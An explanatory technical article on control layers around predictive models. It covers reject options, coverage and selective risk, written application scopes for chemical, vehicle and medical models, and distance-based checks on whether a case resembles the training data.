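# Control layers on predictive models: checks on training scope, data sufficiency and restricted subjects

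## What a control layer is and the three questions it asks

A control layer is the set of checks, thresholds and fallbacks that an organisation places around a learned model to decide which of its outputs people or other software may act on. The learned model is called the predictor, whether it returns a number, a label or a passage of text. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a predictor may send some to a loan officer instead. A chemical company may withhold the predicted toxicity of an unusual molecule, and a chatbot operator may block certain requests before they reach the language model.

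Engineers often call these mechanisms "guardrails". *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends them for any system whose outputs have consequences, from financial decisions to text that users read. Statisticians have studied a narrower version for much longer, under the names "reject option", "selective classification" and "selective prediction".

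### Why a predictor always answers

A trained model is a function that returns a value for any input in the right format, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. A simple credit model multiplies each entry on an application form by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. It still returns a probability if a clerk enters an age of 190. An image classifier with the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse" typically ends in a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Given a photograph of a bridge, it therefore divides the probability among the three animals. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give "cat" a probability of about 94%, whatever the photograph shows. A language model applies the same formula to its whole vocabulary at every step, which is why it can continue any prompt.

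Always making a prediction is a drawback where mistakes have serious consequences, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). The model's own confidence only partly solves this problem. Its highest softmax probability can serve as a warning signal without extra computation, but Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that this probability tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs, and that confidence estimates can become unreliable when the cases in use differ from those in training. In some fields, models rarely have the option to withhold an answer. Most forecasting methods, for example, issue predictions continuously, as Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) observe in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*.

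### The reject option

The idea of a machine that declines to answer comes from character recognition. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. Because of worn print and electrical noise, the signal from a real cheque seldom matched any ideal character, so Chow gave the machine one channel for each character and another for rejection. When the machine selected the rejection channel, it named no character. Chow assigned a loss to every outcome, largest for a misreading and smallest for a correct reading, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Its decision rule is still the starting point for setting thresholds. The 1970 paper examined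 how rejection, which sends a character to a rescan or a human inspector, prevents some misreadings but also discards some readings that would have been correct. The first rejections remove errors with few correct readings lost, but removing the last few errors means rejecting a great many correct readings.

Chow's optimum assumes that the designer already knows the relevant probabilities. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines what a system can guarantee when it has only a finite sample to learn from. It assumes an idealised setting in which the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate rules is perfect. In that setting, a system never errs if it keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. If the set of candidates is finite, the guaranteed limit on the share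 of unanswered cases shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of examples m grows. This limit does not hold in general for infinite sets. For linear classifiers, the paper constructs a distribution of cases on which any learner that must never err has to leave every case unanswered.

### The parts and the two measures

The same paper supplies most of the notation now in use. A predictor f takes a case x and returns f(x). A check g takes the case, and in many designs the predictor's output as well, and returns 1 to let the case through or 0 to stop it. Most checks first compute a score, such as the predictor's confidence or the distance from x to the nearest training example, and compare it with a threshold. When the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the check fires and the fallback takes over. Together:

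**system(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, otherwise the fallback**

In the theoretical literature, the fallback is nearly always abstention, i.e. no prediction for that case. Fallbacks vary more in practice. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where a stopped identification remains as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to examine. When a case must pass several checks, g is their product, g₁(x) · g₂(x) · g₃(x), so a single zero stops the case.

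Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the control layer lets through, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Let E stand for the average over all cases the system receives, y for the correct answer, and ℓ for a loss that equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then:

**coverage = E[g(x)]**

**selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]**

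Multiplying by g(x) removes the stopped cases from the error count, and dividing by coverage gives the error rate among the cases let through. Selective risk equals the ordinary error rate when the check lets every case through and is undefined when it lets none through, so it is hard to interpret without the coverage. Coverage and selective risk also depend on the population of cases, which nobody observes in full, so a deployer can only estimate them from a sample. A distribution shift, a change between the cases used to build or tune the system and those it now receives, can make these estimates obsolete.

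The choice of ℓ affects which check works best. The software that Jürgens and colleagues studied first predicts which substructures a molecule contains, then ranks candidate molecules against that prediction. Uncertainty about the substructures was the best guide to how closely the predicted substructures matched the true ones, but a poor guide to whether the right molecule would rank near the top. A deployer therefore has to decide what counts as an error before comparing checks.

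Suppose a predictor handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. A check stops 200 of these cases, including 60 of the 80 errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Stopped | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All cases | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 800 / 1,000, or 80%, and selective risk is 20 / 800, or 2.5%. A check that stopped 200 cases at random would have caught about 16 errors and left the error rate at 8%, so this check separates good predictions from bad.

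The check also discards 140 correct predictions. These false refusals make up 70% of everything it stopped. Coverage and selective risk do not show them separately, but one of the measures that Hendrickx and colleagues review does, by counting a case as well handled if the system lets a correct prediction through or stops a wrong one. On that measure the example scores 780 + 60 = 840 cases out of 1,000, against 920 with no check, so the check looks harmful. But the measure treats losing a correct answer as exactly as bad as making an error, which is seldom true. The deployer gets 60 fewer errors for 200 uses of the fallback, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about 3.3 times as bad as using the fallback. That is much easier to believe for a missed tumour than for a film recommendation.

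### Three separate questions

The formula treats g as a single function, but a case can be unsuitable for different reasons. It may not resemble the training data, which for a lender's predictor might be past loans to salaried employees. There may be too little information about the case to support a prediction. Or the deployer may forbid the subject or the action.

The owner of a fishing boat applies for a loan with ten years of audited accounts. The lender allows such applicants to be scored, and the file would satisfy any human underwriter. But all the income arrives in two months of the year, a pattern absent from the training data. The case is therefore out of distribution, and the predictor's score is an extrapolation.

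A 22-year-old in a first salaried job applies for credit with a six-week credit history. The training data contain thousands of similar files, so a check on resemblance would not flag the application. But nearly identical files among them ended in repayment about as often as in default. The application therefore fails on data sufficiency, and adding more files of the same kind would not fix that. The same problem occurs in chemistry, where Jürgens and colleagues note that structural isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, can produce almost indistinguishable spectra.

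The last applicant is salaried, has been a customer for twenty years and has complete records. A predictor could estimate fairly accurately from the card payments whether this customer is pregnant, but the lender forbids that estimate, so the subject is restricted. Accuracy doesn't justify making the estimate, because a more accurate one would be more intrusive.

Each applicant can fail one test and pass the other two because the tests depend on different things. Resemblance depends on P(x), how common cases like x are in the training data. Sufficiency depends on P(y | x), how firmly the information in x settles the answer y. Either can be high while the other is low. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a method that models only the density of the training inputs can therefore detect novel cases but not ambiguous ones, while a standard classifier that models only P(y | x) has the opposite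 limitation. Permission depends on neither quantity. It comes from a law, a contract or a policy that somebody has to write down, which is presumably why SE-ML lists prohibited content and regulatory constraints among the rules that a model "cannot be trusted to enforce itself".

Selective risk in its usual form doesn't capture violations on restricted subjects either. A forbidden answer that is correct adds nothing to the error count, so a control layer could let through many such answers and still have a low selective risk. The deployer must count violations separately or include them in the loss ℓ.

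The three questions also do not cover every source of error. Hendrickx and colleagues describe predictors whose form cannot express the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Such a predictor will be wrong in some regions, even about cases that are familiar, well documented and permitted, and more training data will not fix these errors.

### Outside checks and trained limits

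A deployer can build a limit as a separate component or train it into the predictor. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three designs. A separated rejector filters cases without using the predictor. A dependent rejector uses something the predictor produces, usually its confidence. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, which can output "no answer". Here, separated and dependent rejectors are called outside checks, and an integrated rejector is called a trained limit.

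The main argument for outside checks is control. The deployer can add one to an existing predictor, including one bought from a supplier, and can change it without retraining anything, for example by adding a subject to a list of forbidden ones. An auditor can run the check alone on thousands of cases and record exactly when it fires. When the system stops a case, it is clear which component was responsible. A filter that runs first also avoids calling the predictor on cases it stops.

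However, a separated filter often performs worse because it has no access to the predictor's mistakes, and Hendrickx and colleagues report that designers typically use it only to detect novelty. That limitation now looks less firm than it did in 2021. Inácio and colleagues trained a separate model on a forecasting system's past errors, using features such as recent trend and seasonality, to predict how large the next error would be relative to others in the same series. The model runs before any forecast is made. On data from the collections it was trained on, its ranking of cases correlated with the ranking by actual error at between 0.71 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking was weaker on unfamiliar collections but improved after further training on the new data. A separate filter can evidently learn where a predictor fails, but it is then a second learned model, and its own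 training scope also needs checking.

Trained limits avoid that second system. Joint training also lets prediction and rejection adapt to each other, so the model can fit the cases it accepts better because it doesn't have to fit those it rejects. SelectiveNet, a 2019 design that Rabanser describes, is a neural network with one output for the prediction and another for the decision to accept it, both trained towards a coverage fixed in advance. However, changing the coverage may require complete retraining, and an auditor can examine only the combined behaviour because the effects of predicting and rejecting can't be separated inside the model.

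The survey covers classical predictors, but its comparison applies fairly well to language models. A language model trained to refuse certain requests is an integrated design, because it produces refusals as text through the same channel as its answers. The operator has no separate list to inspect, and further training to change what the model refuses may also alter its answers to unrelated questions.

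Many deployers use both, and SE-ML advises arranging the layers so that a harmful output escapes only if several independent checks all fail. Independence matters because two checks that each miss 10% of bad outputs together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same outputs. A dependent check is maintained separately from the predictor but inherits its misplaced confidence, so it lets through wrong answers given with high confidence. An outside check adds most when it uses information that the predictor does not, such as the conditions under which a sensor took its reading. The uncertainty wrapper takes this approach.

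## Deciding where the model may be used and what it may not touch

Someone has to write down what a check should enforce before it can be built. A predictor's application scope is the written description of the cases it may be used for. A program can test a case against the scope only if each limit refers to something recorded about the case, such as a patient's age or a molecule's weight. Chemists, vehicle makers and medical device companies each have an established form for such limits, largely because their regulators ask for one.

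### The applicability domain of a chemical model

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model estimates a property of a chemical, often its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators can accept such estimates in place of some laboratory tests. In November 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed what information should accompany a model submitted for that purpose. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list a defined endpoint (the property being predicted), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and a mechanistic explanation if possible. The domain is included because these models are simplifications, reliable only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms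 of action.

*QSAR for bioconcentration (flow-through fish test) of polychlorinated biphenyls* (Tulp, Tamm and colleagues, 2009) gives an equation that estimates how strongly polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial pollutants, build up in fish. To fall within the equation's domain, a substance must be a PCB with no other functional groups, and three calculated properties of the molecule must be within set ranges. One of these properties, a measure of bonding complexity, must be between 0.21 and 0.65.

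The ranges are not ready to program, because the report adds that values must lie between the training minimum and maximum "± 30%", which can be read in three ways. If the 30% applies to each limit, the range becomes 0.147 to 0.845. If it applies to the width of the range, the result is 0.078 to 0.782. The published figures might also include the tolerance already. A compound scoring 0.80 is inside the domain on the first reading and outside it on the other two. A worse problem is that the published equation gives a logarithm of at least 8.2 for any compound inside the published ranges, while the highest value in the experimental data is 5.92, so the equation and the ranges cannot both be right as printed.

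The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) covers the next step, in which a regulator's assessor checks whether a substance falls within the domain the developer defined. If the substance is clearly outside, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. A substance from an excluded chemical class is outside even if all its measured properties fall within range. Some substances meet neither the inclusion nor the exclusion conditions, and the assessor then has to judge the prediction's reliability from other evidence. A second edition of the framework adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes the framework as a record of its own ten years of evaluating (Q)SAR results.

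A written limit on a model's use has no effect unless someone applies it. ECOSAR, a program from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates toxicity to aquatic life mainly from log Kow, a measure of how much more readily a chemical dissolves in a fat-like solvent than in water. EPA (2017) gives general upper limits for log Kow of 5.0 for short-term effects on fish and water fleas, 6.4 for short-term effects on green algae and 8.0 for long-term effects. It also advises against using the program for chemicals with molecular weights above 1,000. But ECOSAR accepts any chemical without checking it against these limits, so the user has to check by hand.

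The ECOSAR limits also show that a limit may apply to only one kind of output. Above the log Kow limit, the program's number is unreliable, but the chemical dissolves so poorly that EPA expects no toxic effect even in a saturated solution. A check that withheld all output above the limit would discard that conclusion too.

### The operational design domain of an automated vehicle

The corresponding term for vehicles is the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines it as the conditions under which an automated driving feature "is designed to operate". The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, uses the same term in its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aircraft.

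In June 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued a permit for DRIVE PILOT, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives while a person sits ready to take over. The permit allowed the system to operate only on highways, in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour (California DMV, 2023). It excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and weather "determined to impact performance". Speed is easy to test, but daylight needs a definition, perhaps the time between local sunrise and sunset, and "heavy" rain needs a rate in millimetres per hour. The last exclusion gives a programmer no condition to test, because it specifies neither a measurement nor who makes the determination.

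California's current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026 with some provisions taking effect later, push manufacturers to fill such gaps. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also describe how the system identifies bad weather that requires a stop, and how the vehicle reacts when it is outside the domain. It must test on public roads throughout the intended domain, so a wider domain requires more evidence.

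These limits change over time. Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced a software update that lets DRIVE PILOT operate in more situations, including certain construction zones, which the 2023 California permit had excluded. A specification therefore needs a version number that ties it to particular software and a particular permit. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz has since left the system out of the facelifted 2026 S-Class in the United States and fitted a driver-assistance system instead. Other limits change within minutes. California's emergency officials can now close an area to automated vehicles, and the manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The program has to read the permitted values for such a limit from a live feed.

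The intended domain of Waymo's driverless cars includes all speed limits and every type of road accessible for ride-hailing and deliveries (Waymo, 2026). A check on road type would almost never stop such a car, so most of the restrictions have to be on location and weather.

International rules are moving in the same direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, lists what manufacturers would have to describe under the draft technical regulation: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A separate UN regulation on approving such vehicles, provisionally number 185, is not yet in force. The UN notified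 governments of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it will not become binding if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

### The intended use of a medical device

A medical device comes with a statement of its intended use, which typically covers the patients, the equipment, the user and the medical purpose. EU law calls this the "intended purpose" and takes it from the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. In both the EU and the United States, the statement determines what evidence of safety the manufacturer must supply.

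In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Health care providers may use it to detect more than mild disease in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye condition. The authorisation specifies one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA also said providers should not use the software on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy and the software is not meant to evaluate rapid progression.

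A program can check the camera by looking up a single value. Confirming that a patient has no earlier diagnosis is harder, because a clinic's records show only the diagnoses that reached that clinic.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

Suppose an image-reading model is intended for use only on "adults, images from scanner types A and B". To make that testable, the deployer chooses a recorded variable for each condition, lists its permitted values, decides what a missing value means and names a person who may change the rule.

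| Phrase | Variable | Permitted values | If missing | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Age on the day of the scan, from date of birth | 22 to 110 | Stop the case and confirm the date of birth | Clinical safety lead |
| Scanner types A and B | Model name in the image file | Exact names on the approved list | Stop the case and ask the technician | Head of imaging |

The program can then evaluate:

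**in scope = (22 ≤ age ≤ 110) and (scanner model is on the approved list)**

Even restricting a model to adults requires choosing a minimum age. US device regulation treats patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday, while many hospital systems class them as adults at 18, so a 19-year-old would pass a check based on the hospital cutoff and fail one based on the regulation. The upper limit of 110 excludes patients with placeholder birth dates. Some record systems enter 1 January 1900 when the date of birth is unknown, and without the limit the program would accept such a patient as a 126-year-old adult.

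Problems with scanner names are harder to notice. If the approved scanner appears as "A-200" in some files and "A200" in others, a rule that accepts only one spelling will reject legitimate images. A looser rule that accepts any name starting with "A" and containing "200" would also accept the "A-200 Portable", which may produce very different images. The head of imaging should therefore keep a list of the approved scanner's exact spellings and add new ones as they appear.

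Missing values need the most care in exclusion rules. A rule that codes "not pregnant" as "no pregnancy on record" treats patients who were never asked as if they had answered no. Recording the answer as yes, no or unknown avoids this, and the owner can then decide whether "unknown" stops the case or sends a question to the clinic.

Limits can also depend on one another. EPA's weight limit is based on the observation that very large molecules barely pass through the membranes of aquatic organisms. That reasoning fails for some electrically charged polymers, which are highly toxic at molecular weights above a million because they act directly on the gill surface. A single weight limit for every chemical would give wrong results for these polymers, so the program has to identify a chemical's class before it applies the limit.

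### Phrases that do not translate

If a supplier's document refers to "typical patients", the deployer should ask the supplier what it meant, because patient records have no field for "typical". If the supplier doesn't answer, deployers usually use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended one.

One common proxy for similarity to the training data accepts a patient whose age, weight, blood pressure and other variables each fall within the central 98% of that data. This rule rejects some of the patients the model was trained on, and it can accept combinations of values that the model has never seen. If ten such variables vary independently, the chance that a training patient passes on all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the rule rejects about 18% of them. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg may each be within range even though no patient in the training data had both.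 Distance measures address this second problem by comparing whole cases with the training data.

Another proxy is the place of treatment, on the theory that patients at a general hospital are more typical than those at a specialist centre. This is easy to apply, but it misclassifies patients when a specialist holds an ordinary clinic. Postcodes are riskier still because they can stand in for income or ethnicity, in which case the deployer has unintentionally written a discriminatory rule.

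Proxies for "heavy rain" in vehicles have the same problem. A windscreen sensor may react to spray from a lorry on a dry day, and a weather station may be some miles from the storm. The documentation should record whether a proxy more often raises false alarms or misses real cases. A deployer would probably accept some unnecessary stops for rain, but a clinic that turns away a fifth of its patients may abandon the predictor or the check.

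Some phrases should not become rules. "Use with clinical judgement", for example, describes a duty of the person reading the output. A program can confirm that a named clinician signed the result, but not that the clinician used judgement before signing.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Restricted territory is the set of subjects and actions that the deployer forbids. In defining it, the deployer mainly has to choose whether to allow requests that nobody foresaw. These are allowed if the deployer lists what is forbidden and blocked if it lists what is permitted.

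If a lender's list of forbidden predictions contains only whether a customer is pregnant, an analyst can still use card payments to estimate who has started fertility treatment or is going through a divorce. These estimates are comparably intrusive, but the list will block them only after someone has thought to add them, quite possibly because a customer complained. A permitted list with the single entry "probability of default on a personal loan" blocks all of them. It also blocks an analyst from finding customers eligible for a hardship scheme, a use the lender would probably welcome.

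Whether to list permitted uses or forbidden ones depends on how many legitimate uses there are and how bad an unforeseen use could be. A permitted list suits a predictor with a few known uses, because additions are rare enough for somebody to review each one. Nobody could list every acceptable question for a general-purpose chatbot, so its operator has little choice but to forbid certain subjects and keep adding to the list. A bank that uses the same language model only to answer questions about its own accounts can use a permitted list.

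Many specifications combine a list of permitted conditions with a list of exclusions. The DRIVE PILOT permit allows the system only on highways, in daylight and at low speeds, and excludes construction zones and bad weather. When a case appears on both lists, the exclusion must take precedence, or it would have no effect.

Legal lists of forbidden uses tend to need exceptions. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. To apply the exception, a program needs to know the purpose of a request, which may not be clear from the request. People can also word the same request in countless ways, so matching free text to a list usually takes a second model, such as a classifier trained from the written rules.

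### Who sets the limits, and who wins

The developer knows what the training data contained, and the deployer knows which cases the model will receive. A regulator may know neither in detail but can refuse permission. Under most of the laws described above, the developer proposes the limits and the regulator accepts or narrows them. For example, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) explains that California's 2026 rules allow the DMV to restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it.

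The AI Act divides this work between the provider and the deployer. For high-risk systems, the provider's instructions must state the intended purpose, and the deployer must follow them. A deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Under the original text, most of these obligations start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

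When the parties set different limits, the safe rule is to admit only cases that all of them allow. If the developer supports patients from 18, the regulator has authorised use from 22 and the hospital wants the predictor only for patients over 40, the program admits only patients over 40. The hospital can narrow the scope by itself, but it cannot extend it to 16-year-olds just by editing the rule, since that changes neither the training data nor the authorisation. US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its authorised indications, but the doctor is then relying on evidence from outside the authorisation, and the record should show who made that choice.

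Two regulators may also approve the same area at different times. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* dates the DMV's approval of the company's wider operating area, which includes San Diego and Sacramento, to 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees passenger service, approved the matching safety plan only on 14 August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). In the almost nine months between the two approvals, a map with a single "approved" boundary would have been ambiguous. The specification therefore needs a separate, dated entry for each permission.

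Taking the narrowest limit works only if somebody is free to leave a case unanswered. EPA must decide on every new chemical a company submits, including those no model covers. For chemicals that appear to lie outside the domain, its staff and managers assess the uncertainty qualitatively, in light of the decision at hand. The OECD framework allows something similar when no laboratory test is technically possible and a regulator still needs a number. In such cases, the person deciding can still use the limit to recognize that the number is an extrapolation.

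## Checking whether a case resembles the training data

A written application scope excludes only the conditions that somebody thought to name. The fishing-boat owner met all of the lender's conditions, but no loan in the training data had a similar pattern of income. A resemblance check looks for such cases by measuring each new case's distance from the training data. The simplest score needs two stored numbers per variable, while the most computationally demanding needs several separately trained networks.

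### Range checks and leverage

A range check stores the lowest and highest training value of each variable and passes a case only if every value lies between them:

**minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every variable j**

This check takes only two comparisons per variable, and it is easy to see why it flagged a case. As the example of height and weight showed, it can pass unfamiliar combinations of values, even impossible ones. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) gives an example that uses diabetes data. The authors' software searches for the inputs that give the highest predicted outcome. When restricted only by the range of each variable, it returned a patient with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL.

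Leverage takes the relations between variables into account. It comes from linear regression and measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data. If X is the table of training data, with one row per case and one column per fitted coefficient, then:

**h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x**

The variance of the model's fitted value at x is h(x) times the noise variance, so high leverage also means an uncertain estimate. The average leverage of the training cases is p/n, for p coefficients and n cases, and statisticians usually set the limit at two or three times that average. The impossible patient had a leverage of 8.62, against a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. Computing leverage takes only one matrix inversion in advance and roughly p² multiplications per case.

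Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to twenty training points, ten at x = 40 and ten at x = 60. The mean is 50, each point lies 10 units from it, and the squared deviations sum to 20 × 100 = 2,000. The formula becomes:

**h(x) = 1/20 + (x − 50)²/2,000**

A straight line has two coefficients, so three times the average leverage is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. At x = 75 the leverage is 0.05 + 625/2,000, or about 0.36, so the check flags the case. At x = 50 it is 0.05, the lowest possible value, although no training point is closer than 10 units. If the true relationship is a straight line, that low value is correct, because the two groups of points determine the line most precisely at their midpoint. But points at only two values of x cannot show whether the relationship is curved, so the data give no evidence that the line holds between them.

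For models other than linear regression, Ash and colleagues use Hotelling's T², (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄), where x is the case being checked, x̄ is the average training case and Σ describes how the variables vary together. T² rises and falls with leverage, so it misses the same cases.

Even so, distance from the centre can reveal problems that a model's error estimate misses. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a linear model of daily passengers at a Chicago train station, fitted to records from 2001 to 2016. For Friday 5 June 2020, during the pandemic, the model predicted about 20,700 passengers, with a 95% interval from 16,600 to 24,900. The actual number was 1,950. The interval was no wider than the one for a Friday in August 2016, when the model was accurate. But the inputs for the 2020 date, which were earlier passenger counts at twenty stations, lay further from the centre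 than the inputs for 99.7% of the training days.

### Nearest neighbours and density

Nearest-neighbour distance ignores the centre and looks for the closest training example:

**distance(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖**

At x = 50 the distance is 10, so a check with a limit of 5 flags the case. The deployer has to keep the training data available, which may be a problem with patient records. A simple program also compares every new case with all n examples, although a search index can reduce that work. Somebody must decide how to scale the variables, such as whether a year of age counts for as much as a kilogram of weight. The method also treats every record as equally reliable, so if a clerk had typed one of the 40s as 50, the distance at x = 50 would be zero and the case would pass.

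Density estimates reduce that problem by counting how many examples are nearby. Kernel density estimation places a small bump over each training point and adds up the bumps. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates*, use a dome-shaped bump whose height is proportional to 1 − u², where u is the distance from the training point divided by a chosen width. Beyond that width the height is zero. They convert the density into a dissimilarity between 0 and 1:

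**d(x) = 1 − density(x) / highest density at any training point**

With a width of 5, a case at x = 42 has u = 0.4 and a dissimilarity of 0.16, and a case at x = 50 has a dissimilarity of 1. The clerk's single mistyped record would lower the dissimilarity at x = 50 only to 0.9. The table applies all four checks to three cases. The limit for the nearest-neighbour distance is 5, and the density check flags a case when d reaches 1.

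| Check | x = 50 | x = 62 | x = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, 40 to 60 | Passes | Fires | Fires |
| Leverage, limit 0.3 | 0.05, passes | 0.12, passes | 0.36, fires |
| Nearest neighbour, limit 5 | 10, fires | 2, passes | 15, fires |
| Density, limit 1 | 1, fires | 0.16, passes | 1, fires |

The range check is wrong twice here, if one accepts that a case 2 units from ten training points is familiar.

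Density estimation takes about as much computation per case as a nearest-neighbour search, but it works less well as the number of variables grows. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals creates ten billion cells, and a million training examples can occupy at most one in ten thousand of them, so nearly every new case falls in an empty cell. Schultz and colleagues used at most 25 variables and recommend reducing longer lists before applying the method.

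### Scores from inside a neural network

A photograph has far too many variables for these methods, and distances between raw pixels mean little, since shifting a picture slightly to the left changes most of them. Engineers therefore measure distance between a network's internal features, the numbers in the layer just before its output. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

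**score(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)**

Here e(x) is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ again records how the features vary together. The network computes e(x) anyway, so the check adds only a few matrix multiplications.

Checks that rely on a network's features can miss unfamiliar cases, because training rewards a network only for learning features that separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar case as stranger than a random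 familiar one.

An ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task, offers a different signal. The models should agree where the training data settled the answer and may differ elsewhere. For a numerical prediction, the score is the standard deviation of their answers. For a classifier, it is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement:

**disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)**

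H is entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. If one model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50–50, the disagreement would be zero, because both would rate the ambiguous picture as equally likely to be a cat or a dog.

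Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one, and all five can make the same mistake. If straight lines were each fitted to a different resample of the twenty points in the example, their predictions would be closest together at x = 50, which is where leverage fails. Li and colleagues point out that adding more familiar data makes every plausible model converge on the same answer, even for unfamiliar inputs. In their test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, an approximate version of this method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. The spread of an ensemble's predictions also needs calibrating against actual errors. In one test by Schultz and colleagues, the uncalibrated estimates were poor for every group of cases, whether near the training data or far from it.

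### A reactor model and a materials model

Researchers at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory built a nearest-neighbour check for reactor instruments and called it a "data supervisor". Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, give its full name as Laplacian distributed decay for reliability, or LADDR. Its score is:

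**reliability = exp(−2D)**

D is the distance to the nearest training example, scaled separately for each variable. The score is 1 for an exact match and decays towards 0 as D grows. Engineers set the scale by choosing an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the zone around a training point in which the score stays above 0.2. With a diameter of 0.36, the score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.08 and to 0.2 at 0.18. In the tests, LADDR rejected predictions that scored below 0.5.

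The predictor was a neural network that estimated the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is hard to measure directly. The data came from simulated accidents in which one of a reactor's two coolant pumps slowed down. The network trained on a tenth of the data from accidents where the pump kept at least 52% of its normal speed. The researchers tested it on the rest of that data and on 250 more severe accidents, in which the pump fell below 39%. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10°C. In the terms used for coverage and selective risk, their counts give:

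| | Familiar accidents | More severe accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Error rate with no check | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Coverage | 74.2% | 50.0% |
| Selective risk | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Share of correct predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

The check kept selective risk low even in accidents unlike any in the training data. But the network was only slightly less accurate on those accidents, and LADDR rejected half of the network's predictions, even though more than half of the rejected ones were correct. Chen and colleagues defend this, arguing that a prediction with no training data to support it should be rejected even if it happens to be right. A reactor operator might well agree if the fallback is safe.

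Two features of the test probably made LADDR look more effective than it is. The network was deliberately poor, so there were many large errors to catch. LADDR also compared the predicted fuel temperature, as well as the two inputs, with the training records. It could therefore reject a wrong temperature even when the inputs were familiar, which makes it partly a second predictor. The test involved only these three variables.

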